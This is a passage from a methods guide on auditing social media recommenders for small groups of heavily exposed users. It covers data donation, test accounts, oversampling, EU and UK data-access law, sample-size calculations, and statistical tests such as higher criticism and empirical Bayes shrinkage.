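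In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) calls the current process fragmented and largely retrospective. Each platform has its own format. Volunteers have to request the file, wait for it and upload it, and some will give up before they finish.

Donated files usually list what a person watched, which is better evidence of what they were shown on some platforms than on others. On TikTok, the list is close to what the recommender showed, because each video starts to play as soon as it appears. On YouTube's home page, someone may see 20 thumbnails and click one, and their viewing history will omit the other 19.

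Mosnar and colleagues could check the data that TikTok provides under the GDPR because they knew exactly what their own automated accounts had done. The viewing histories matched their records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that people used only through the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. An auditor who relied on a website user's file could wrongly conclude that the recommender had responded only to what the user watched.

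Deleted videos can make users' exposure to harmful content look lower than it was. If a file contains only links, researchers can't label videos that have since disappeared, and platforms are more likely to remove harmful videos than harmless ones. Suppose 10% of the videos someone saw were harmful, and by the time of the study, half of those and 5% of the rest are gone. Only 5.5% of the remaining videos are harmful. The auditor should therefore report how many links no longer work and save copies of the videos soon after receiving a file.

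### Test accounts

With a test account, the auditor chooses the user's age, country, searches and viewing habits, and a person, a script or an AI agent operates the account. This lets the auditor study a kind of user who is too rare to recruit. But the auditor has invented this user, so the results don't show how many real people behave the same way.

*Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes two tests of Instagram run in November 2026 by the Nexus Project, a research group that studies antisemitism. The researchers opened several new accounts and searched for terms related to Jewish people. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was a video of an AI rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. After the researchers watched antisemitic Reels, Instagram's short videos, for less than an hour, nearly everything in the feed was antisemitic.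 More than half of this content came from verified accounts.

Meta replied that the group's report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had remained consistent since 2025. But a stable prevalence figure doesn't contradict the test, because a few heavily skewed feeds would barely change that figure.

Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the news site Futurism, then ran a separate test, described in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026). The reporter opened an account and searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", without liking any posts or following anyone. The top results already included hateful memes and conspiracy theories. The reporter tapped on some of these posts and browsed several accounts that shared them. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour.

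Meta said that creating an account to engage with such content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This objection is fair if the home feed results are taken to show that a search for "rabbi" is enough to fill a feed with hatred. Neither test shows that, because the Nexus Project deliberately watched antisemitic videos and the reporter tapped on hateful posts. The objection is much weaker for the search results, which contained hateful posts before the reporter had tapped on anything. Real people also tap on such posts, if only out of curiosity or disgust. Meta could use its logs to count how many new accounts get a feed like this on their first day, which would be a better answer than a prevalence figure.

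The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Escaping the Matrix* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. In May 2026, the campaign group ran two new Instagram accounts that followed only mainstream creators, one focused on wellness and the other on fitness. Over three days of 45-minute sessions, Instagram showed both accounts increasingly extreme posts, up to translated Nazi propaganda. The group says this happened without any active intent on the user's part. However, someone still decided how long each account stayed on each video, and a recommender can treat that time as a sign of interest.

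These tests would be more convincing with comparison accounts and a count of the posts. Futurism's articles mention neither, so an auditor has no exposure rate to compare with other feeds. One comparison account wouldn't be enough, because recommenders show different videos even to accounts that do the same things. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two identical accounts side by side on TikTok, the hashtags on their videos were only 10% similar on average. Among all the comparison accounts with the same settings, similarity ranged from 2% to 28%. An auditor therefore needs several accounts of each type to separate the effect of the invented user's behaviour from this variation.

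Good test accounts also take a lot of work. The TikTok audit took about nine person-months, and TikTok banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit. The servers that the researchers used to make accounts appear to be in other countries may have caused the bans. Some of these servers were not where the provider said they were. Since such errors can affect both bans and recommendations, auditors should check each account's apparent location before they start.

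### Recruiting more people from a suspected group

An auditor who has some idea of where to find members of a small group can include many more of them in a panel or donation study. The auditor oversamples the suspected group by recruiting extra people from it, then gives each of them less weight when calculating figures for the whole platform. Chen and colleagues did this with heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed resentment.

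Suppose fans of combat sports make up 5% of platform B's users but 80% of the 10,000 people who see mostly street fights. The table compares a random panel of 1,000 people with one in which half the people are fans.

| | Random panel | Panel with extra fans |
|---|---|---|
| Fans in the panel | 50 | 500 |
| Highly exposed people among the fans | 8 | 80 |
| Other users in the panel | 950 | 500 |
| Highly exposed people among the others | 2 | 1 |
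| Total of highly exposed people | 10 | 81 |

The second panel has eight times as many highly exposed people for the same number of participants. Without weights, though, it would suggest that 8.1% of all users are highly exposed. To correct this, the auditor calculates

weight = group's share of all users / group's share of the panel.

Each fan gets a weight of 5%/50% = 0.1, and everyone else gets 95%/50% = 1.9. The weighted share of highly exposed people is (80 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 0.99%, which is almost exactly right.

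Recruiting extra fans has two drawbacks. First, the one highly exposed person who isn't a fan counts as much as 19 fans. If the panel happened to include two such people, the estimate would rise to 1.2%, and if it included none, it would fall to 0.8%. Second, the panel is less precise for the platform as a whole. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² / 1,810, or about 550. So for estimating the platform's mean exposure rate, this panel is about as precise as 550 people chosen at random. An auditor who wants to estimate both the mean and the tail well might recruit 200 or 300 extra fans instead of 450.

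Oversampling works only if the auditor suspects the right group. If the highly exposed people on B had nothing in common that a survey could detect, extra recruits from any group would be no more useful than random ones.

Weighting also can't correct for highly exposed people who refuse to take part. They may be ashamed of their feeds or afraid that a researcher will report them. Teenagers may need a parent's permission, which means telling the parent what the study is about, and someone with a severe eating disorder may be too ill to take part. Suppose that 20% of ordinary users agree to join the panel but 5% of highly exposed people do. The 500 fans would then include about 23 highly exposed people instead of 80, and the weighted estimate for the platform would be about 0.3% instead of 1%. The weights would still be correct for the number of fans, so checking them wouldn't reveal that highly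 exposed fans were underrepresented.

The bias could also go the other way, because people who are upset about their feeds might be especially keen to show them to someone. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, since people who decline to take part provide no feeds to study. An auditor can ask them one or two questions about what they see and compare their answers with the participants' answers. Recruiting through clinics or support groups may reach people who would ignore an advertisement, but their feeds may differ from those of people who aren't getting help.

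Logs avoid this problem. Park's audit used records from ordinary use without asking users for separate consent to the research, so nobody could drop out. This helps in measuring the tail, but the people with the most sensitive viewing histories had no say in whether they were studied. Strict limits on access are a reasonable condition for such research.

### Legal access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to company data. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large because at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use them each month. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Designated services have to assess the risks that their recommenders pose, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and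 give researchers access to data. Auditors can use the alternative feed as a baseline for measuring amplification.

Article 40 of the Act has separate rules for public and non-public data. Researchers apply to the company for public data, such as posts and their view counts. According to Snurblog, a blog by the media researcher Axel Bruns, X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The Commission has fined X under the Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*, the Commission's decision treats charging for public data as an unlawful restriction when researchers have no dedicated alternative. Under the decision, a company also can't refuse public data just because a researcher isn't affiliated with an institution.

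Public data can help an auditor find and label harmful posts, but they don't show who saw those posts. To detect large skews that reach only a small share of users, an auditor needs non-public data, which fall under Article 40(4).

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for these requests. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns reports the conditions that the social scientist Katrin Weller listed in a talk. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, study a systemic risk to the EU, meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. They don't have to be based in the EU.

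In a survey that the Irish regulator published in September 2025, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications through this route in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened. Nobody had obtained data by then, according to an official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators still had not approved any applications in mid-September, according to Bruns' account of Weller's talk.

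In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect in other ways, and for non-public material such as users' reports of bad content and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria.

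Some of the reasons were formal. Goanta and Iamnitchi both work full time at universities, but they failed to prove their status as researchers because some of their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the regulator assesses only documents in English or Irish. Two other reasons would matter more for a study of small groups: the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it asked for, and it had not shown that it could keep the data secure. Researchers studying small groups would need records of many people over weeks or months, which are harder to justify and more sensitive than most of what this team requested.

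Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but few small research groups can follow it, which may partly explain why there have been so few applications.

### Individual records or only totals

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines how regulators and companies interpret the word. The introductory part of the regulation lists examples, including profile data, engagement histories and the results of companies' own experiments. Profile data and engagement histories are records about individual users, so the law doesn't appear to limit researchers to totals. Experimental results would also be valuable, because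 researchers could use them to look for groups that a pooled effect hides.

Many companies favour a narrower meaning of "data". Annabell finds that they tend to present data as ready-made, anonymised totals, and that X objected to giving access to raw data. Amazon and Booking.com instead argued that the term should cover only raw quantitative datasets. That would exclude internal documents but might suit an auditor studying what users were shown. Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data for researchers.

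Meta's argument could block a study of the tail even if the company accepted that researchers were allowed to have individual records. If Meta has no labels for street fights, it could say that exposure rates for them don't exist and it has no duty to produce them. Researchers could ask for the viewing histories and label the videos themselves, but this would require far more sensitive data.

A more modest request would be for the number of users in each band of exposure. For platform B, that would be 990,000 users with a long-run rate below 1% and 10,000 with a rate between 50% and 70%. These counts would reveal the small group without including anyone's viewing history. Separate counts by age, country and language would also give some idea of who is in the group, although the company might have to merge very small cells to protect privacy. Researchers would still depend on the company's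 labels, so they should ask for a random sample of labelled items to check.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no comparable law, but Boutopoulou reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. For now, American auditors depend on volunteers, test accounts, companies' cooperation and documents from lawsuits, such as the YouTube figures on teenagers' viewing time.

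In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system for giving online safety researchers access to data, but no such system is operating yet. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the work of an expert group that spent a year on the problem and found that researchers still face significant barriers.

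Boutopoulou, lead author of the group's final report, describes three ways forward: clearer legal protection for collecting public data, better procedures for data donation, and an independent body that would give researchers access to data held by the platforms. Only the independent body could provide records of people who don't volunteer, and it will take the longest to set up because the government still has to decide on its funding, design and relationship with the platforms.

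Boutopoulou also mentions that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics to its data interface in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Both were important for research on what people post, but they would not have been enough to detect skews that reach only small groups, because an auditor can't use public posts to reconstruct individual feeds.

### How quickly results age

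Even good data on a recommender may soon be out of date. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok's main feed, one of them more than three and a half years old. The earlier studies had found that following a creator changed a new account's feed the most, while watching a video had about as much influence as liking it. In the new audit, watching a video had the strongest effect. The similarity between the feeds of identical accounts had also dropped from 35% to 10%.

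Chance probably doesn't explain this, because Mosnar and colleagues ran some of their tests twice with new accounts and found no significant differences between the runs. But the recommender may not have changed as much as the results suggest. The likes and follows missing from the accounts' GDPR files may never have reached the recommender. If so, following would have seemed to have little effect only because TikTok's website didn't register it. The team also had to update the test accounts' interests, since one of the original studies had used a sports event from that year.

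The choice of measure also mattered. A shift towards less popular videos is a common sign of personalisation. When accounts watched random videos for longer, the popularity of the videos they saw dropped by only 2%, while it dropped by 38% for the comparison accounts. By that measure, watching for longer seemed to make feeds less personalised, but a measure based on hashtags suggested the opposite.

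Mosnar and colleagues could not determine how much of the change came from the recommender and how much from new videos on TikTok, because the earlier researchers had not published the videos shown to their accounts. One team's code was missing essential parts, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. Rebuilding the audit took much of the nine person-months.

Suppose an audit finds 10,000 people for whom 60% of recommendations fall in the audited category, and the company then changes its ranking. The only way to check whether the change worked is to repeat the audit with the same definitions, so it makes sense to budget for a second round from the start. The auditor should keep the code, the settings of each account or panel, and a dated copy of every item with its label. A later team can then apply its own labels to the items from both rounds, so that a stricter definition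 of a street fight isn't mistaken for a change in the recommender.

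## How many users and items an audit needs

Before collecting data, an auditor has to decide how many users to record and how many items from each. With too few users, the sample may not include anyone from the small group. With too few items per user, the auditor can't tell members of the group from ordinary users who happened to see a few more street fights than usual.

### Finding at least one member

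If a group makes up a share p of all users, a random sample of n users includes at least one member with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the affected group, an auditor needs a random sample of 29 users if the group is 10% of all users, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A random sample of 361 people, the size of Bisbee and colleagues' panel, would have a 97% chance of including someone from a 1% group but only a 30% chance of including someone from a 0.1% group.

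One member of a group provides little evidence about it. To have a 95% chance of including at least ten members, an audit needs a sample of about 1,570 users if the group makes up 1% of users, or 15,700 if it makes up 0.1%.

If an auditor records n users and finds none who are highly exposed, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that such users make up less than 3/n of all users. After 1,000 users and no case, the limit is 0.3%, which could still be three million people on a platform with a billion users. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n.

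Medical researchers often use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for the effect in such a trial, and an audit needs the same check. If a browser extension detects only half of the highly exposed users because the others watch on their phones, the limit doubles to 6/n. If highly exposed people are a quarter as likely as others to join a panel, finding no cases among 1,000 participants is compatible with a highly exposed group of about 1.2% of users.

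Logs that cover almost every user can still miss a small affected group. *Missing data as data* argues that a count of zero from nearly a whole population is stronger evidence of absence than a zero from a small part of it, but still shows only that cases are rare. Suppose a company checks 99% of its users and finds nobody affected. The rule of three would give a very low upper limit on the share of users affected, but it assumes that the missing users are like the rest. If they are missing because they switched off logging, the affected group could in principle include all of them, which is 1% of users.

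### Why a comparison of means needs so many users

Suppose a company tests a new ranking that adds 10 percentage points of political posts to the feeds of 1% of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The mean rises by 0.1 points. If exposure rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the number of users needed in each arm of the experiment is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 0.1², or about 39,000.

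The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real effect) at 80%.

Inside the group, the difference is 10 points, and the same formula gives four users per arm. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, and a t-test needs six per arm. So the company could detect the effect with 12 members of the group or with 78,000 users chosen at random.

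If a skew affects 1% of users, finding 12 affected people means screening about 1,200 users. If it affects 0.1%, the audit would have to screen about 12,000, but a pooled comparison would need 3.9 million users per arm. The number to screen grows in proportion as the affected group shrinks, while the pooled sample grows with the square, so a group one-tenth the size requires a pooled sample 100 times as large. This happens because pooling dilutes the effect faster than it reduces the standard error. In the 1% case, adding the unaffected 99% of users divides the effect by 100 but the standard error by only about 10.

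Drug trials use the same approach, known as enrichment. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes simulations by Simon and Maitournam, who found that testing a drug only in patients with a biological marker requires far fewer participants if fewer than half of patients have the marker and the drug doesn't help the others. The drawbacks are more screening, slower recruitment and a severe loss of power if the test for the marker is unreliable. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab went through such a trial, according to *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*.

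An auditor would also need more users if the screening question were unreliable. Suppose it identifies 80% of the group but also selects 5% of everyone else. Then only 14% of the people selected are members, and the average effect among everyone selected drops from 10 points to 1.4. The experiment now needs about 200 people per arm, and the company has to screen about 7,000 users to find them, which is still less than a tenth of 78,000.

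Technology companies often analyze only the users a change could have affected, which they call triggered analysis. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including everyone else dilutes the effect and adds noise. However, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) finds that unaffected users can help an experiment that still lacks power, if those users' figures vary little.

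A company can still estimate the effect on the whole platform from the small group alone. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes multiplying the effect among affected users by their share of all users. In the example, this gives 10 points × 1% = 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the pooled comparison of 78,000 users. This method works only if nobody outside the group is affected and the company knows the group's size.

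The company has to define the group using data it recorded before the experiment. If it picks the users with the highest exposure during the experiment, many of them will have had high exposure by chance, and the groups it picks in the two arms may contain different kinds of people.

### How chance makes ordinary users look skewed

Suppose an auditor records 50 items from each of 10,000 users. The true rate of exposure to street fights is 5% for 100 of these users and 1% for the rest. The auditor flags anyone whose 50 items include three or more street fights.

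An ordinary user has a 1.4% chance of seeing that many, so the rule flags 137 of the 9,900 ordinary users. It flags only 46 of the 100 skewed users, so just a quarter of the flagged users are skewed.

Recording more items per user helps a lot. With 200 items per user and a threshold of eight, the auditor flags about 89 people, 79 of whom actually receive skewed recommendations.

Chance also distorts the measures of the tail and can make a platform appear to have one when it doesn't. On platform A, everyone has a rate of 1%, but if an auditor sampled 50 items per user, the worst 1% of users would appear to have a mean rate of 6.3%.

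These calculations assume that each item is a separate draw. Real feeds come in runs, since someone who has just watched one fight may get another straight away. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, warns of a similar problem with repeated queries to one model, which contain less information than their number suggests. If a user's items come in sessions of m, and items within a session have a correlation of ρ, then

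effective number of items = number of items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If 200 items come from sessions of 20, and items in the same session have a correlation of only 0.05, they are equivalent to about 103 independent items. Collecting 20 items on each of ten days is therefore better than collecting 200 in one evening.

### Overdispersion tests

An auditor can ask whether users differ at all before asking who is skewed. If everyone had the same exposure rate, the counts of street fights would vary only by chance, by an amount the auditor can calculate. Extra variation, which statisticians call overdispersion, means that true rates differ. For t items per user,

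variance of counts / variance expected by chance = 1 + (t − 1) × variance of true rates / (mean rate × (1 − mean rate)).

In the example with 100 skewed users and 50 items each, this ratio is 1.075. With 10,000 users, chance moves the ratio by about 0.014 in either direction, so the excess is clear. With 1,000 users, chance moves it by about 0.045, and the auditor couldn't be confident that the excess was real.

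The test has the same weakness as the Gini coefficient. On platform C, which has no small group, the ratio is still about 1.74. People's tastes differ on a real platform, so a large enough sample will nearly always show overdispersion. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out a skew than for finding one.

It also works poorly for very small groups. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015) proved in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* that, in very large samples, the closely related chi-squared test on count data has no power against moderate skews if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of users. For a million users, that square root is 1,000. The group's skew is too small to detect against the squared noise from everyone else.

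### Shrinkage estimates

A shrinkage estimate moves each user's raw exposure rate towards the platform's typical rate, and moves it further when there are few items from that user. In the example, someone who was shown three street fights in 50 items has a raw rate of 6%. But ordinary users outnumber skewed ones by 99 to 1, so by Bayes' rule this person has only a 15% chance of being skewed, and the best estimate of their rate is 1.6%. The chance rises to 49% with four street fights and 83% with five.

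That calculation uses the true share of skewed users, which an auditor doesn't know. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the same data by finding a distribution of true rates that would produce the observed counts. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) showed that this can recover the distribution much more accurately than a list of raw rates, even with few observations per person. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proved that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely is about as good as any method can be when there are many more people than observations per person. When the number of observations per person, t, is small, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/√t for raw rates.

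Adding users can't lower the worst-case error below a limit set by the number of items observed per user. Vinayak and colleagues measure error as the average distance the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. With t observations per user, every method has a worst-case error above 1/(4t), which is 0.5 percentage points for 50 items. A group of 1% of users with rates 4 points higher changes the distribution by only 0.04 points on this measure. The estimate may be more accurate than the worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will reveal such a group.

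*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) applied these methods to hiring experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications, some with distinctively white names and some with distinctively black names, to real job adverts. Each employer received only a few applications, much as an auditor may have only a few items per user. An employer that ignored race and called back two of four applicants, two white and two black, would have a one in six chance of calling only the white ones, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of discrimination. In one experiment, however, 34% of the employers making two callbacks called only the two white applicants, and the data from all employers implied that at most 56% of those making two callbacks treated the races equally. By Bayes' rule, at most 1/6 × 0.56/0.34, or 27%, of the employers with that pattern did not discriminate.

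Kline and Walters estimated that with ten applications per job, an investigator could detect 7–10% of discriminating employers while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. If the investigator instead accused every employer with a p-value below 0.01, most of the accusations would be false. Even that low detection rate of 7–10% might be enough for a regulator that needs a few solid cases, but it isn't enough to measure a group's size.

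Researchers often leave out the uncertainty in shrinkage estimates. In *Reasonable uncertainty*, Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025) reanalysed the Mexico City experiment, one of the three. Kline and Walters had estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. When Gu and colleagues allowed for sampling error, this lower limit fell to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, it fell only from 97% to 88%. An auditor should be similarly wary of any conclusion about a user that depends on one or two items.

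### Rare and weak signals

A group can be detectable even if it is too small to move the mean and its members are too mildly skewed to stand out individually. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this situation from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 results significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

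To use the test in an audit, an analyst first gives each user a p-value, the probability that an ordinary user would see at least as many street fights. For any level α, about a share α of ordinary users should have p-values of α or less. The higher criticism statistic measures the excess:

HC(α) = √N × (share of users with p-values up to α − α) / √(α × (1 − α)),

where N is the number of users. Tukey's example gives −0.43, so there is no sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin's contribution was to calculate this for every level up to, say, 50% and take the highest value, because the analyst doesn't know in advance where the excess will be.

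The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 10,000 users with 50 items each, 100 of them at 5%.

| Street fights seen | Users expected if everyone is at 1% | Users expected with the small group | HC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3,950 | 4,003 | 1.1 |
| 2 or more | 894 | 957 | 2.2 |
| 3 or more | 138 | 183 | 3.8 |
| 4 or more | 16 | 40 | 6.0 |
| 5 or more | 1.5 | 12 | 8.6 |

The evidence is strongest far out in the tail, where there are about 12 users instead of the expected one or two. In their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated how high the maximum gets by chance. For samples of about this size, it exceeds 3.3 less than 5% of the time, so 8.6 is far above what chance would usually produce. The 3.3 threshold applies only if the analyst ignores p-values below 1/N, which make the statistic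 erratic.

A high score shows that some users' recommendations are skewed, but it doesn't identify all of those users. Of the 12 users with five or more street fights, about ten belong to the skewed group. The other 90 members have fewer than five and can't yet be told apart from ordinary users.

### When no test can succeed

Donoho and Jin also describe a detection boundary, a limit beyond which every test fails. In their model, each user has a score that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the small group are higher by some shift. The group is a share N^(−β) of the N users, and the shift is √(2r × log N). For groups smaller than the square root of N, which means β is above 1/2, detection requires

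- r > β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is higher.

In a sample of a million users, a skew affecting 100 of them can be detected reliably only if it shifts them by at least 2.1 standard deviations. For a group of ten, the minimum is 3.1. If the shift is smaller, even an analyst who knew its exact size and the size of the group could do little better than guess whether the skew exists. The higher criticism test detects larger shifts without that knowledge if the sample is large enough.

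The auditor can increase the shift by recording more items. For a user with t items,

shift = (group's rate − ordinary rate) × √t / √(ordinary rate × (1 − ordinary rate)).

With rates of 5% and 1%, this is 2.8 for 50 items and 5.7 for 200.

The test can need a very large number of users to detect a weak signal. Donoho and Jin calculated an example with a small shift in a group as large as the square root of N, where their theory predicts that the test will succeed once N is large enough. With ten billion users, more than the world's population, the test's expected score was only 2.3, below the 2.5 that chance typically produces. The test works at realistic sizes when the signal is stronger. In Donoho and Jin's later simulations with a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by two standard deviations, the test results with and without the shifted group were well separated.

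Detection can also be impossible, however extreme the skew, when an audit records very few items per user. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, proved this for yes-or-no data in which both answers are equally likely for ordinary cases. If half of all political posts favour one party and an auditor records ten posts from each of a million users, about 980 ordinary users will see only posts for that party by chance. A group of 100 people who see nothing else would add little to that number. With 30 posts per user, almost no ordinary users would see only that party's posts, so the group would be obvious. As a rough guide, Mukherjee and colleagues find that the number of observations per user has to be well above the natural logarithm of the number of users, which is about 14 for a million users. Rare categories need fewer items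 per user, because an ordinary user is much less likely to see a run of, for example, street fights by chance.

A simpler test also works for rare categories. Arias-Castro and Wang show that when ordinary users are expected to see only a few items of the category, checking the most extreme user detects very small groups about as well as higher criticism does, once the auditor corrects for the number of users tested. In the example with 50 items, this test would detect the group about 69% of the time, by finding a user who was shown seven or more street fights.

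### Ordinary variation and shared items

The p-values in the table assume that every ordinary user has a rate of exactly 1%. If some users see more fights because they like boxing and wrestling, the test will reject that assumption, and the auditor may report a skew that is only a difference in taste. Donoho and Jin met a similar problem in genetic data, where measurements varied more than they expected from theory. They tried rescaling the scores to match the observed spread, and separately tried shuffling the data to see what chance alone would produce. In data on leukaemia, rescaling gave a p-value of about 0.00005 and shuffling gave about 0.01. Both results were significant, but an auditor should expect the strength of the evidence to depend heavily on how they model ordinary users.

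An auditor could avoid this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, run a separate binomial test on each category in two tables of counts and combine the p-values with higher criticism. An auditor could treat each user as a category, with one table for the ranked feed and one for the chronological feed. If both feeds are the same length and a user sees eight fights in the ranked feed and two in the chronological feed, that user's p-value is 5.5%. A taste for boxing that affects both feeds equally would not count as a skew.

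Users are also not independent, because they see the same items. Suppose 1,000 users see 500 street fights in total. If each fight is a different video, chance moves the total by about 4.5%. If the fights come from five viral videos that each reached about 100 users, the total depends on which few videos went viral that week, and chance could move it by about 45%. A viral fight would also raise the counts of many ordinary users at once, which could trigger the higher criticism test.

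*Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) models each observation as the sum of an overall mean, a user effect, an item effect and a remainder. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) analysed customer and item data from Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, and found that ignoring the dependence between observations that share a customer or an item understated variances by factors of 3 to 954.

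*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a practical way to estimate the margin of error. The analyst repeatedly draws a random set of users and, separately, a random set of items, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. This tends to overstate the uncertainty slightly, which is safer for an auditor because it lowers the risk of wrongly accusing a company.

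### A planning table

Because of these complications, a formula gives only a starting point. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), which covers tests of Google's and Facebook's rules on political adverts, recommends simulating the whole study before collecting data. An auditor can simulate a platform with a small affected group, as well as viral videos and boxing fans, then draw a sample, run the planned analysis, and repeat this a thousand times. The share of runs that detect the group is the study's power. The auditor can estimate the false alarm rate by running the same simulation without the group.

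The table gives starting values for such a simulation, with ordinary users at 1%. The user counts give a 95% chance of including at least ten members. The item counts are enough to identify about 80% of those members while keeping at least 90% of flags correct.

| Size of group | Group's exposure rate | Random users | Items per user | Items to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 155 | 160 | 25,000 |
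| 10% | 11% | 155 | 40 | 6,200 |
| 10% | 60% | 155 | 4 | 620 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,570 | 225 | 353,000 |
| 1% | 11% | 1,570 | 60 | 94,000 |
| 1% | 60% | 1,570 | 4 | 6,300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 15,700 | 300 | 4,700,000 |
| 0.1% | 11% | 15,700 | 70 | 1,100,000 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 15,700 | 6 | 94,000 |

The item counts are minimums because they assume independent items, perfect labels and no differences in taste among ordinary users. The number of users needed depends only on the group's size, and oversampling can reduce that number.

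Labelling in two stages saves work when the skew is mild. Suppose street fights make up 5% of the items shown to 1% of users. The auditor could label 50 items from every user, then 200 more only from users with at least two street fights in the first 50. This cuts the average from 250 items per user to about 70, but misses the 28% of the affected group who saw fewer than two street fights in the first 50.

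## Testing groups named in advance

An auditor who suspects that a recommender treats certain people differently, such as teenagers or one party's supporters, can test those groups directly. The auditor must list the groups before seeing the data, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find a gap somewhere by chance. The auditor then sorts users into the groups, estimates the recommender's effect on each, tests whether the effects differ, and corrects for the number of tests. This method can only find skews in the listed groups.

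### Measuring the difference between two effects

Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a new ranking. Diet videos go from 2% to 3% of what adults see, and from 4% to 9% of what teenagers see. To test whether the change affects teenagers differently, the auditor fits the model

exposure rate = a + b × teen + c × new + d × teen × new + error,

where "teen" is 1 for teenagers and 0 for adults, and "new" is 1 for the new ranking and 0 for the old one. The effect of the new ranking is c for adults (1 point) and c + d for teenagers (5 points). The coefficient d, here 4 points, is called an interaction and measures how much the two effects differ.

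Researchers often test each group separately instead of testing the difference between groups, and conclude that the groups differ if only one effect is significant. The blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* gives an example of why this is wrong. Two experiments find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

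Detecting a difference in effect between groups takes more data than detecting an average effect. With two groups of equal size, the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so an auditor needs four times as many users to detect a difference as large as the overall effect. If one group is only 1% of a random sample, the auditor needs about 100 times as many users as for the overall effect. Oversampling that group avoids most of this increase.

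### Joint tests for many groups

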